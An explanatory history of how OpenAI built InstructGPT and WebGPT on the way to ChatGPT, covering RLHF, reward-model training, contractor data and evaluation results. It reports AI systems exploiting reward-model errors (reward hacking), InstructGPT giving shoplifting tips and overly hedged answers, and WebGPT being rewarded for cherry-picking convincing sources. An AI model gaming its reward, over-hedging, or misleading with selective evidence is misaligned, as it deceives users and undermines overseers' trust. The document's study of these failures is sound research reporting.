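# From InstructGPT to ChatGPT: how the November 2022 research preview was built, released and received

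## How language models worked before they followed instructions

On 30 November 2022 OpenAI, an artificial-intelligence company in San Francisco, released ChatGPT, a chatbot that anyone with an account could use free on the web. OpenAI (2022) called the release a research preview, meaning an early version that would collect users' feedback, and co-founder Sam Altman described it as an "early demo of what's possible", according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now*. ChatGPT ran on a language model from the GPT-3.5 series, which had finished training early that year. OpenAI had adapted the model for conversation with a method it had used on an earlier group of models, InstructGPT.

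That method makes sense only against the background of what a language model did without it, which was often something other than answering.

### Predicting the next word

Given a passage of text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). Engineers train it on an enormous body of writing, most of it from the web. At each position in that writing, the model predicts the next token, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token more probable. To produce text, software picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the passage, feeds the longer passage back into the model and repeats the process. A model with only this training is called a base model.

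Nothing in the procedure singles out a question as something that calls for an answer. A question is a piece of a page, and the model continues the page. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) locates the trouble here: GPT-3, the company's large base model of 2020, had learned to predict the next word of internet text, which is a different thing from doing what a user wants. The same OpenAI post includes an example. The prompt was:

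> Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences.

GPT-3 continued:

> Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old.

The model then wrote more requests of the same form, about relativity, the big bang and evolution. Jan Leike, who headed alignment research at OpenAI, told Axios in *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that the model is "trying to guess a pattern if this was text on a random webpage". A line like the one about the moon could easily appear in a list of exercises, where the next line would be another exercise.

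*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper that introduced InstructGPT, gives more examples of this behaviour. When asked the purpose of a list in a short computer program, GPT-3 wrote four answer options labelled A to D, as in an exam, and stopped without choosing one. When asked in French for a story about a time-travelling frog, it wrote three more story assignments in French. Ouyang and colleagues hand-picked these prompts to illustrate the behaviour, and they add that GPT-3 did answer the programming question about half the time. A base model may therefore either answer a question or continue with more questions, depending on what kind of page the prompt resembles.

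### Prompting by example

A user who wanted an answer had to write the beginning of a page on which the answer was the natural next thing. The standard way was to put a few worked examples in front of the request. For the moon landing, such a prompt might look like this:

```
Topic: Why it rains
For a six-year-old: Clouds are full of tiny drops of water.
When the drops get too heavy, they fall.

Topic: Why we sleep
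For a six-year-old: Playing all day makes your body tired.
Sleep gives it time to rest and grow.

Topic: The moon landing
For a six-year-old:
```

The model is the same as before, but with the changed prompt, the most probable continuation is a short, simple account of the moon landing.

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that presented GPT-3, called this few-shot prompting. They typically used between 10 and 100 examples, as many as fitted into the 2,048 tokens that GPT-3 could take in at once. They called it one-shot prompting when they gave a single example, and zero-shot when they gave only an instruction. On TriviaQA, a test of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with many. Few-shot prompting needed only a few dozen examples and no retraining, whereas the older approach was to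 retrain a model for each task on thousands or even hundreds of thousands of labelled examples.

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier model of its type. Brown and colleagues also trained smaller versions, down to 125 million parameters, to test the effect of size. Across their benchmarks, scores rose with size under all three kinds of prompting, but they rose fastest in the few-shot condition. Scale helped the models pick up patterns from examples more than it helped them follow bare instructions. This matters for later arguments about how much of ChatGPT's appeal came from a bigger or better base model, because in 2020 a larger model widened the gap between what skilled prompters and casual users could get out of it.

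Customers adapted by writing prompts as unfinished text for GPT-3 to continue. The schematic examples of these prompts in Ouyang and colleagues' paper include few plain requests. One is a heading for boys' names, followed by two names and the number 3 with nothing after it. In another, the user pastes in a passage and then writes, as if telling a story, that a second-grader asked what it meant and the narrator put it in simpler terms. The prompt stops where the simpler version should begin.

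Finding opening text that made GPT-3 follow instructions well took effort even for insiders, and members of the public could hardly be expected to do it. When Ouyang and colleagues wanted a fair version of GPT-3 to compare with their own models, two of them, Ryan Lowe and Diogo Almeida, held a contest. Each spent an hour looking for the text that would best put GPT-3 into an instruction-following mode, and Almeida won.

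### Training on human judgements

The other remedy is to change the model so that the request alone is enough. Fine-tuning does this by training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of data. OpenAI's method had three parts, and the moon-landing prompt can illustrate all of them.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes first. A hired person reads the prompt and writes a good answer, perhaps two sentences that a child could follow. The model trains by the same next-token prediction as before, but every text is now a request followed by a helpful reply. After enough of these examples, the model continues a request with a reply. The drawbacks are that a person must write every example and that the model sees only good answers, so it gets no information about which of its own answers are bad, or how bad.

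Comparisons supply that information with less work. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and a person ranks them. A second model, the reward model, is then trained on the rankings. It takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a number, and training adjusts it until the preferred answer tends to get the higher number. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, compared such numbers to the Elo ratings of chess players. The gap between two rewards predicts how often a person will prefer one piece of behaviour to another, just as the gap between two ratings predicts how often one player will beat the other. They asked for comparisons because in some domains people found them easier to give than scores. The method also works when the judge could not do the task, since someone who cannot write a good poem may still recognise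 the better of two.

The last part uses reinforcement learning, in which a program acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and an algorithm adjusts the program to make highly rated actions more frequent. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the action is an answer and the score comes from the reward model. The language model answers the moon-landing prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and the algorithm makes similar answers slightly more or less probable. This process can cover many answers without a person reading each one.

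OpenAI used an algorithm called Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which company co-founder John Schulman and colleagues had published in 2017. "Policy" is the field's word for the program being trained, and "proximal" means that PPO keeps each adjustment small. Caution is necessary because the reward model only estimates what people like. If training pushes too hard for a high score, the language model can learn to give answers that exploit errors in the estimate and that no person would choose. To guard against this, Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the score whenever the model strayed far from its supervised version.

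InstructGPT's training method grew out of earlier work on games and simulated robots. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues, a group from OpenAI and the AI company DeepMind, showed contractors pairs of video clips one or two seconds long and asked which was better. From a few hundred to a few thousand such choices per task, their programs learned to play Atari games and move simulated robots without access to the game's score or any other built-in measure of success. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip, a movement for which there was no obvious formula. Their stated motive was concern that an AI system might pursue an objective that differs from what people want. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) added recorded human play to the comparisons, and InstructGPT would also combine demonstrations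 with human judgements. The 2018 method beat pure imitation in seven of nine games, but in some cases the program exploited flaws in the reward model. In 2019 and 2020 OpenAI researchers, with Daniel Ziegler and then Nisan Stiennon as first authors, applied the approach to text, above all to summaries. Ouyang and colleagues took their procedure for InstructGPT from these two projects and placed the whole line of work, including the robots, in a research programme to align AI systems with human intentions. The projects also had people in common. Tom Brown, who co-wrote the 2017 paper, is the first author of the GPT-3 paper, and Leike had moved from DeepMind to lead alignment work at OpenAI.

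### OpenAI and its customers, 2020–2021

OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside developers in the summer of 2020 through an API, an interface that lets a developer's software send in text and receive a continuation. The announcement on 11 June (OpenAI, 2020) described the API as "text in, text out" and told developers that they could program it by showing it a few examples, a technique called few-shot prompting. Access began as a free two-month private beta, and OpenAI planned to sell the product to businesses, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020). Developers could also type prompts and read the results on a web page called the Playground. A text box connected to a GPT model therefore existed well before ChatGPT, but access required joining a waitlist and the model needed carefully written prompts. Ouyang and colleagues note that the first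 people on the waitlist were OpenAI employees.

OpenAI gave several reasons for selling access instead of publishing the model. It needed revenue, few outsiders could afford to run such a large model, and it could cut off customers who misused an API but couldn't do the same with a published model. It reviewed each application before launch and considered those that let users generate large amounts of text from any prompt especially open to abuse. By that standard, a free general-purpose chatbot would have been among the riskier applications a customer could propose. Kahn (2022) reported in *OpenAI says its making progress on "The Alignment Problem"* that the API was still OpenAI's only commercial product in January 2022.

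Two groups with different histories now worked on language models inside the company. The alignment team had come to them through the summarisation work and had been applying human feedback to text since before GPT-3 existed. Schulman, who had specialised in reinforcement-learning algorithms since graduate school, came later with a team of his own. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, he said that GPT-2, the 1.5-billion-parameter model of 2019, had not convinced him that language models would change everything. "It was really after GPT-3 that I pivoted what I was working on", he said, and his team changed direction with him. By his account, GPT-3's capabilities drew the reinforcement-learning specialists to language models. He was recalling this some four years later, after his project had become famous, but he was specific about the order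 of events.

Schulman told Patel that base models "basically do autocomplete", and people at OpenAI wanted a model that would answer a question when someone asked it directly. To train one, they needed examples of plain instructions, but GPT-3's customers seldom sent any because they had learned that such prompts worked badly. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had contractors write the first batch, based partly on the uses that applicants on the API waitlist had described. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on the contractors' demonstrations, without yet using a reward model, and offered the result to API customers as a beta in January 2021.

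## InstructGPT: training GPT-3 to follow instructions

During the January 2021 beta, customers typed instructions into the new model in the Playground, giving OpenAI the plain requests it had lacked. OpenAI used these prompts for the next round of training, and customers saw a notice of this whenever they switched to one of these models. On 27 January 2022, OpenAI announced the resulting models as InstructGPT and made them the default on its API. OpenAI wrote that this was the first time it had applied its alignment research to its product.

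Ouyang and colleagues published the full account in March. According to a note on the paper's first page, the work was a joint project of OpenAI's Alignment team, led by Ryan Lowe and Jan Leike. The twenty authors include Paul Christiano, who had left OpenAI by then, and John Schulman. They used "alignment" to mean that a model should act on its user's intentions. These include explicit requests, such as asking for two paragraphs, and intentions that usually go unstated, such as not wanting the model to invent facts or cause harm.

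### The contractors and the prompts

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. In a screening test, candidates flagged sensitive passages, ranked model answers and wrote replies to delicate prompts. They also said which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge. OpenAI's researchers had already done the flagging and ranking themselves, and looked for candidates who agreed with them about 75% of the time and whose written replies earned an average of 6 out of 7. Selecting contractors for agreement with the researchers affects how the results should be interpreted. Of the 19 contractors who answered a later survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and about three-quarters were under 35.

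Even after screening, two contractors who compared the same pair of answers agreed only 72.6% of the time. OpenAI's own researchers had agreed with one another at about the same rate (73%) in the earlier summarisation project. Because people disagreed about which answer was better, no model could have pleased all of them.

The prompts came from contractors and customers. Contractors wrote the requests modelled on API applications, as well as tasks of their own choosing and instructions with several worked examples. Customers' prompts came only from the Playground, not from their finished products. The team removed near-duplicates and personal details and took no more than about 200 prompts from any one customer. It also split the data by customer, so the test prompts came from customers whose prompts were not used in training. At least 96% of the data was in English.

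Each part of the method had its own dataset:

| Training stage | Prompts by contractors | Prompts by customers | Total | What contractors added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 11,295 | 1,430 | 12,725 | A written answer |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | 33,207 | A ranking of 4 to 9 model answers |
| PPO | 0 | 31,144 | 31,144 | Nothing |

The SFT figure overstates the variety of tasks because, when a contractor wrote one instruction with several examples, the team made several training prompts from it by choosing different examples each time. The customers' share of prompts grows from one row to the next, and all the prompts used for reinforcement learning came from customers.

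### From demonstrations to a reward model

For the supervised stage, the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on the written answers, making 16 passes through them. After the first pass, the model was already overfitting, becoming worse at predicting the wording of answers it had not trained on. But people's ratings of the model's own answers kept improving with more passes. The reward model measures how much a contractor would like an answer, which is evidently different from how well GPT-3 predicts what a contractor would write.

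The reward model was a 6-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. The team replaced its last layer, which normally produces a probability for every possible next token, with one that outputs a single number. They also tried a 175-billion-parameter reward model, but its training could be unstable and using it would have greatly increased the compute needed for reinforcement learning. They therefore used the same 6-billion-parameter reward model to train language models of all three sizes in the study: 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters.

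A contractor who ranks several answers makes many comparisons at once. If the order is A, B, C, D, the ranking contains six pairs: A beats B, C and D, B beats C and D, and C beats D. Nine answers give 36 pairs. Training adjusts the reward model to make the following quantity, its loss, as small as possible:

$$
\text{loss}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\; E_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]
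$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y_w$ is the answer in a pair that the contractor preferred, and $y_l$ is the other answer. $D$ is the set of all such comparisons. $K$ is the number of answers ranked for the prompt, and $\binom{K}{2}$, or $K(K-1)/2$, is the number of pairs they form. $r_\theta(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for an answer, and $\theta$ is the set of parameters that training adjusts. $E$ is an average over the data. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability, so it converts the gap between two scores into the predicted chance that a person will prefer the higher-scoring answer.

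Suppose the reward model gives A, B, C and D the scores 2, 1, 0 and −1. The gap between A and B is 1, and $\sigma(1)$ is about 0.73, so the model predicts that a person will choose A over B 73% of the time. If the contractor chose A, the pair adds $-\log 0.73$, or 0.31, to the sum. If the contractor had chosen B, the pair would have added $-\log 0.27$, or 1.31, and training would have moved the two scores closer together and eventually reversed their order. The gap between A and D is 3, so the model predicts that a person will choose A 95% of the time, and the pair adds only 0.05. The loss, averaged over all six pairs, is about 0.21. If all four scores were equal, every prediction would be 50% and the loss would be 0.69.

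Only the differences between scores matter, so adding 5 to every score would change nothing. The team shifted the scores so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged 0.

The researchers also trained the reward model on all the pairs from one prompt together. When they instead shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, each answer came up several times in different pairs, and the model overfitted within a single pass through the data.

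To check whether the reward model had learned only the tastes of particular people, the researchers divided the contractors into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. The reward models predicted the choices of people in the training groups 72.4% of the time and those of the left-out group 69.6% of the time. The drop is small, and both figures are near the rate at which the contractors agreed with each other.

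### The reinforcement-learning objective

Reinforcement learning began from a GPT-3 that had gone through the demonstrations twice, with some of GPT-3's original training text mixed in. Each round covered a single customer's prompt and a single answer, and there were 256,000 rounds over about 31,000 prompts, or roughly eight answers to each prompt. PPO adjusted the model to raise this quantity:

$$
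\text{objective}(\phi) = E_{(x,y)\sim D_{\pi_\phi^{\mathrm{RL}}}}\left[r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\phi^{\mathrm{RL}}(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\right] + \gamma\, E_{x\sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\left[\log \pi_\phi^{\mathrm{RL}}(x)\right]
$$

The model in training is $\pi_\phi^{\mathrm{RL}}$, with parameters $\phi$, and $\pi_\phi^{\mathrm{RL}}(y\mid x)$ is the probability that it gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The first average is over customers' prompts and the model's own answers to them. Each answer contributes its reward $r_\theta(x,y)$ minus a penalty. The penalty depends on the ratio of the answer's probability under the model in training to its probability under $\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}$, a frozen copy of the supervised model from which training started. If the two probabilities are equal, the ratio is 1, its logarithm is 0 and there is no penalty. The penalty increases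 as the answer becomes more probable than it was at the start of training.

The coefficient $\beta$ sets how heavily the model is penalized for drifting from the supervised model, and the team used 0.02. If the model now assigns each token of a 100-token answer twice the probability that the supervised model did, the logarithm of the ratio is 100 × 0.69, or 69, and the penalty is 69 × 0.02, or about 1.4. The drift improves the overall score only if it raises the reward by more than that. On the reward model's scale, an answer that scores 1.4 higher than another is predicted to be preferred 80% of the time. People rated the results poorly both with no penalty and with a penalty 100 times the chosen one.

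In the last term, $x$ is a passage from $D_{\text{pretrain}}$, the text on which GPT-3 was originally trained, rather than a customer's prompt. The model scores higher when it gives that passage a high probability, so this term continues GPT-3's training in next-token prediction. The number $\gamma$ sets the term's weight. Ouyang and colleagues call the version with $\gamma$ at 0 PPO and the version with $\gamma$ at 27.8 PPO-ptx. In their paper, InstructGPT refers to PPO-ptx.

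The process can be repeated, with contractors ranking the new model's answers, a new reward model trained on those rankings, and another round of reinforcement learning. Most of the comparisons in the study used answers from supervised models, and some used answers from models already trained with PPO.

### Which answers people preferred

In the main test, contractors ranked different models' answers to prompts from the reserved customers. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85 ± 3% of the time, and 71 ± 4% of the time when GPT-3 was given the opening text that had won Almeida and Lowe's contest. They also preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. For these customers' requests, fine-tuning helped more than a hundredfold increase in size did, though that may not be true in general.

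Most of the models fell into a clear order, from worst to best: plain GPT-3, GPT-3 with the special opening text, the supervised model, and the models trained with PPO. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to the large supervised model 73.4 ± 2% of the time, which is the best evidence in the paper of what reinforcement learning added to imitation. But the supervised model was already well ahead of GPT-3, so some of the improvement came from written examples alone.

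The design of the comparison favoured InstructGPT in two ways, and Ouyang and colleagues checked both. First, customers had written the test prompts for a model that followed instructions, which put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. When the researchers repeated the comparison with prompts that customers had sent to ordinary GPT-3, the results changed little. Second, the judges had also supplied the training data. A separate group of contractors, who had supplied none of that data and had taken no screening test, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. However, they came from the same two hiring companies, so the check does not show what a wider public would have preferred.

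Other groups had already fine-tuned models on instructions more cheaply, by reusing existing data. The FLAN and T0 datasets, both from 2021, consist of items from academic test collections (classify this review, answer this question about a passage) with a written instruction in front of each. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on about a million examples from each dataset. These models did about as well as GPT-3 given a good opening text and slightly worse than the supervised model, which had trained on fewer than 13,000 prompts. InstructGPT beat the FLAN model 78 ± 4% of the time and the T0 model 79 ± 4%.

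The InstructGPT paper's explanation is that academic datasets favour tasks with answers that a program can mark. Classification and question answering made up only about 18% of what customers asked for, whereas open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. InstructGPT had an advantage in this comparison because both its training prompts and the test prompts came from OpenAI's customers. The practical lesson is that these prompts were an unusual asset, since a laboratory without a product would have found it hard to collect a similar record of what people typed into a language model.

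### Truthfulness, toxicity and bias

People could prefer one answer over another for its style alone, so the researchers also measured specific faults. On tasks where the answer should contain only information the user supplied, such as summarising an article, contractors found invented content in 41% of GPT-3's answers and 21% of InstructGPT's. These figures combine all model sizes.

The evidence that InstructGPT was more truthful about general knowledge is weaker. TruthfulQA is a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Ouyang and colleagues write in one place that InstructGPT gave true and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, and in another that human ratings showed "small but significant improvements". The second description is safer, because they also thank Owain Evans and Stephanie Lin, two of the test's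 creators, for pointing out that its automatic scores exaggerated the gain. The 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT did slightly worse on the test than a GPT-3 of the same size, even though people preferred its answers to those of the largest GPT-3.

Whether InstructGPT was less toxic than GPT-3 depended on the instruction. The researchers gave the models the openings of sentences, many of them offensive, and measured how toxic the continuations were. When told to be polite and respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic continuations than GPT-3. With no instruction, this advantage disappeared. Because its training had made it better at following instructions, InstructGPT was more toxic than GPT-3 when told to be as biased and offensive as possible. The large InstructGPT model then averaged 0.40 on an automatic toxicity scale from 0 to 1, against 0.29 for GPT-3.

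InstructGPT did not improve on GPT-3 in tests of social bias. The tests used pairs of sentences that differ in one respect, such as whether a mechanic is "he" or "she", and an unbiased model would assign both the same probability. The two models scored almost the same, but with an instruction to be respectful, InstructGPT favoured one sentence of the pair more strongly than GPT-3 did. Ouyang and colleagues found no clear pattern in which sentence it favoured. It seemed more certain of its choices whether or not they matched a stereotype.

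Some of InstructGPT's habits can be traced to its training data. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it replied that there were many theories and gave several. The researchers suspected that few training prompts had contained false premises, so the model had not learned to reject them. When asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, the model explained at length that nobody could accurately predict the outcome. The researchers had told contractors to reward humility about what one knows, and the reward model had apparently learned to give hedged answers high scores, even on easy questions. Axios called the hedging "overly deferential" on the day of the launch.

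Contractors had also put helpfulness to the user first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations because, according to the paper, these were what the researchers really cared about. One sample shows the effect of the training priority. When asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, GPT-3 responded with more questions of the same sort, including how to get away with murder, while InstructGPT gave practical tips, such as switching bar codes and bribing an employee. Ouyang and colleagues called this tendency to follow harmful instructions perhaps the greatest limitation of their models, and left training a model to refuse for later work.

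### The alignment tax

Training for customers' requests made GPT-3 worse at some other things. The paper's term for such a loss is an alignment tax. With PPO alone, scores fell on reading comprehension, on translation and on a test of everyday reasoning. The table gives the scores of the 175-billion-parameter models, first without examples in the prompt and then with them:

| Test | GPT-3 | PPO | PPO-ptx |
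|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v2, questions about a passage | 64.3 / 69.8 | 43.7 / 52.0 | 59.9 / 69.9 |
| DROP, questions that need counting or arithmetic | 27.5 / 35.3 | 13.1 / 27.8 | 15.2 / 33.3 |
| French to English translation | 38.9 / 39.9 | 24.2 / 26.6 | 34.3 / 36.8 |
| HellaSwag, choosing a sensible continuation | 78.1 / 79.1 | 74.3 / 75.9 | 80.7 / 82.0 |

The drop on SQuAD v2 from 64.3 to 43.7 is severe for a procedure meant to make a model more useful. The pretraining term in PPO-ptx recovered most of the loss on reading comprehension and translation when the prompt contained examples, and on HellaSwag the final model beat GPT-3. The term helped much less on DROP without examples, where InstructGPT scored just over half as much as GPT-3. The purely supervised model scored only 15.8 on the same test, so reinforcement learning was not the only cause.

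The researchers also tried a simpler remedy on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, raising $\beta$ to hold it closer to where it started. Even at a hundred times the usual value, the lost scores did not fully return, and the reward fell sharply. Continued training on the original text worked better because it protected the older skills directly while still letting the model change how it answered customers. Contractors liked PPO-ptx's answers about as much as plain PPO's. The additional text doubled the training time.

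The alignment tax, the capability a model loses when it is aligned, mattered to the Alignment team because developers would have a reason to use unaligned models if aligned ones were noticeably less capable. That reason would grow stronger as the systems became more powerful. Ouyang and colleagues therefore called the low tax good news for RLHF, but acknowledged that they had only reduced it.

### What the fine-tuning cost

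Training the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days of computing, according to the paper. One petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion calculations per second for a whole day. The supervised model of the same size took another 4.9 petaflop/s-days and PPO-ptx took 60, together less than 2% of the original figure.

These numbers exclude the contractors' work and failed experiments, but Ouyang and colleagues state that even with both included, the total was a fraction of what GPT-3 had cost. They concluded that, at least for the kinds of tasks their customers wanted, spending more on aligning existing models would achieve more than training larger ones.

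OpenAI inferred in its announcement that so little training could hardly have taught the model much that was new, and that one way to see the process was that it "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had but that prompts could rarely bring out. InstructGPT's performance on computer code and on languages other than English fits this view. Both made up a tiny part of the fine-tuning data, yet InstructGPT answered questions about code more reliably than GPT-3 did and could follow an instruction in French, though it sometimes replied in English. GPT-3 could also do these things with careful prompting. Fine-tuning was cheap because it brought out skills that the expensive base model had already acquired.

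### The models that customers received

The InstructGPT that developers used in 2022 was a different model from the one in the paper. According to a footnote in the announcement, the API models were updated versions, trained on the same human feedback data with a "similar but slightly different training method". In VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls out new text-generating models that it claims are less toxic* (2022), Connor Leahy, a co-founder of the research group EleutherAI, welcomed InstructGPT as one of the first uses of RLHF in something "consumer-facing".

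Late in 2022 OpenAI published a fuller description of its models. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, responds to that description because its author had spent months blaming RLHF for odd behaviour in an API model called text-davinci-002. OpenAI had trained both that model and its predecessor, text-davinci-001, by a method it called FeedME. The models learned by imitation, through supervised fine-tuning on contractors' demonstrations and on model answers that contractors had rated 7 out of 7. OpenAI used PPO for the next model, text-davinci-003. Reinforcement learning may still have influenced the FeedME models indirectly. When a commenter on the post asked Leike which models had written the top-rated answers, he replied that it was a mix of earlier trained ones, and some of those may have gone through reinforcement learning.

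The name InstructGPT covered all of this, and OpenAI kept using it. *GPT-4 API general availability* listed the three davinci models together as due for retirement by January 2024 and described their replacement as "InstructGPT-style".

Leike told VentureBeat that about half of the API's traffic already went through InstructGPT models before they became the default, and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, said that the more aligned models were doing much better in the market. This is good evidence that paying customers wanted a model that followed instructions, but poor evidence for the value of reinforcement learning in particular, because the beta had started with models trained on demonstrations alone. The controlled comparison with the supervised model is much better evidence of what PPO added.

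### Whose preferences, and for which tasks

Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they had aligned the model partly to their own preferences. The contractors made the choices, but the researchers had selected people who tended to agree with them, written their guidelines and settled doubtful cases in a shared chat room. The 85% preference for InstructGPT therefore means that it did better by a standard OpenAI had largely set. The use of unscreened contractors makes the figure somewhat more independent, though OpenAI was paying them too.

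The contractors also had to guess what customers wanted, because they did not know who had sent a prompt or why. To save money, usually only one person labelled each comparison, so disagreements over sensitive material could go unnoticed. In its launch report, VentureBeat objected that the researchers had not studied how contractors' backgrounds might have biased the models, and cited findings that annotators tend to label phrases in African-American Vernacular English as toxic. The paper concedes that when a text concerns a minority, its members' judgement may deserve more weight than the average, which the method had no way to give.

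The customers were also an unusual group. For most of the project they had come off the API waitlist, and they used the model mainly for writing. Only 8.4% of their prompts were classified as chat, and many of those were scripts. To talk to an assistant, a customer would write a line describing the AI as helpful, clever and very friendly, add a greeting, a reply and the actual question, and leave the AI's next line blank for the model to complete. Another example in the paper is a script for a bot called Marv that answers questions reluctantly and sarcastically.

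InstructGPT could write the next line of a conversation, but each round of its training used only one prompt and one answer, and did not reward the answer for how the conversation went afterwards. OpenAI did not yet have a dataset of conversations written for training, with a trainer supplying both sides. Customers who wanted to chat still had to describe the conversation in the prompt first.

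## WebGPT and GPT-3.5: the two sources of the chat project

While OpenAI's Alignment team trained GPT-3 to follow instructions, another group at the company was trying to make it answer factual questions reliably. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, December 2021) described a version of GPT-3 that searched the web before answering and supported its answers with passages from the pages it had read. John Schulman, who co-led the project with three other researchers, later traced ChatGPT back to it. Long Ouyang and Jeff Wu, the first two names on the InstructGPT paper, advised the group. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano had suggested the project. The suggestion to work on factual errors came from Dario Amodei, who by then was at Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff.

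InstructGPT could answer only from what its parameters had retained from training. This was a problem for users and for the contractors who judged its answers, because a contractor comparing two explanations of why the sea is salty might not know which was true. WebGPT's quotations were meant to help both groups check its answers.

### A browser made of text

GPT-3 could only read and write text, so the researchers built a web browser that worked entirely in text. At each step, software gives the model a written summary containing the question, the part of the page it has reached and a few other details. The model outputs one command, the software carries it out through the Bing search engine or on the current page, and the model receives a new summary. It has no other memory of the earlier steps. A short run might consist of these commands:

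```
Search why do cats purr
Clicked on link 3
Scrolled down 2
Quote: [a passage from the page]
Back
Clicked on link 5
Quote: [a passage from another page]
End: Answer
```

Whenever the model quotes a passage, the software stores it with the page's title and domain name. Browsing stops when the model outputs an end command or reaches the limit on either commands (100 in the tests) or quoted text. The model then receives the question and the stored passages and writes its answer from them.

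A contractor could now check whether the passages supported an answer without researching the subject. Nakano and colleagues expected this to make judgements more accurate and more consistent between contractors. But they also saw that training a model this way would reward it for picking passages that contractors found convincing, even if those passages misrepresented the evidence as a whole.

Without fine-tuning, GPT-3 could not use the browser because it had never seen the commands. Contractors answered questions with a graphical version of the same browser while the software recorded their actions. They produced about 6,000 demonstrations, 92% for questions from ELI5, a dataset taken from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", where people ask for simple explanations. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate the recorded commands. Contractors then made about 21,500 comparisons between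 pairs of answers. The researchers trained a reward model on some 16,000 of these and kept the rest for evaluation.

### Choosing the best of 64 answers

The best version of WebGPT used what Nakano and colleagues call rejection sampling, or best-of-n, instead of reinforcement learning. The 175-billion-parameter model went through the whole process 64 times for each question, the reward model scored the 64 answers, and the software kept the highest-scoring one. This method requires no training beyond that of the supervised model and the reward model.

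Repeated attempts are useful on the web because a search can easily go wrong. If each attempt has a 5% chance of finding and using an excellent source, the chance that at least one of 64 independent attempts does so is 1 − 0.95<sup>64</sup>, or about 96%. The reward model then only has to score the better answer above the others.

Contractors preferred the best of 64 answers, as scored by a reward model, to a single answer from the same supervised model 68% of the time. The researchers also trained the supervised model with PPO, the algorithm used for InstructGPT, but contractors preferred the resulting model's answers only 58% of the time. Combining PPO with selection was hardly better than selection alone. One possible reason is that both methods optimize for the same reward model's scores, and PPO is more likely to exploit its errors. Another is that PPO makes a model's answers less varied,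 which leaves less to choose from.

The 58% is well below the 73% rate at which InstructGPT had beaten its own supervised version. The tasks were too different for a strict comparison, but the gain from reinforcement learning clearly depended on the setting. It also depended on how good the supervised model was. Much of PPO's initial lead over imitation disappeared once the researchers tuned the supervised model more carefully, by adjusting the number of passes through the demonstrations and the randomness of its output.

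Selection takes a lot of computation for each answer. With 64 attempts of up to 100 commands each, one answer could take as many as 6,400 commands. PPO requires most of its computation during training, and Nakano and colleagues found that it gave some benefit when little computing power was available for each answer. A chatbot that must reply quickly to many people faces the same limit.

### How WebGPT compared with people

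In the first of two tests on ELI5 questions, contractors compared WebGPT's answers with those that human demonstrators had written using the same browser, and preferred WebGPT's 56% of the time. A system that imitated the demonstrators perfectly would be expected to score 50%, so Nakano and colleagues took the result as a sign that training on comparisons had improved WebGPT in ways that demonstrations could not. They conceded that imitation alone might also exceed 50% if it averaged out the demonstrators' occasional mistakes.

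The second test compared WebGPT's answers with the highest-voted Reddit answer to each question, and contractors preferred WebGPT's 69% of the time. The best earlier system had reached 23%, though with much less computing power. For this test the researchers removed WebGPT's citations, since Reddit answers seldom have any, and hired new contractors who had not seen the detailed instructions.

Nakano and colleagues considered the 69% figure less meaningful than the comparison with their own demonstrators, for three reasons. Many ELI5 questions attract only a few careless replies. People post on ELI5 because they want an original, simplified explanation, which the contractors had not been told to look for. WebGPT's style also differed from that of Reddit users, so judges could probably tell the two apart.

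On TruthfulQA, the set of misleading questions also used to test InstructGPT, 75% of WebGPT's answers were true and 54% were true and informative, which was better than GPT-3 but worse than people. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, GPT-3 predicted seven years of bad luck, whereas WebGPT replied that you might cut yourself and that people might be angry with you. But WebGPT also repeated a source's claim that a wish can come true "by the power of thought", and it tended to accept the assumptions in a question. Nakano and colleagues worried that citations would make such answers look more authoritative than they were, and that people would rely on them too much.

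### From single answers to conversation

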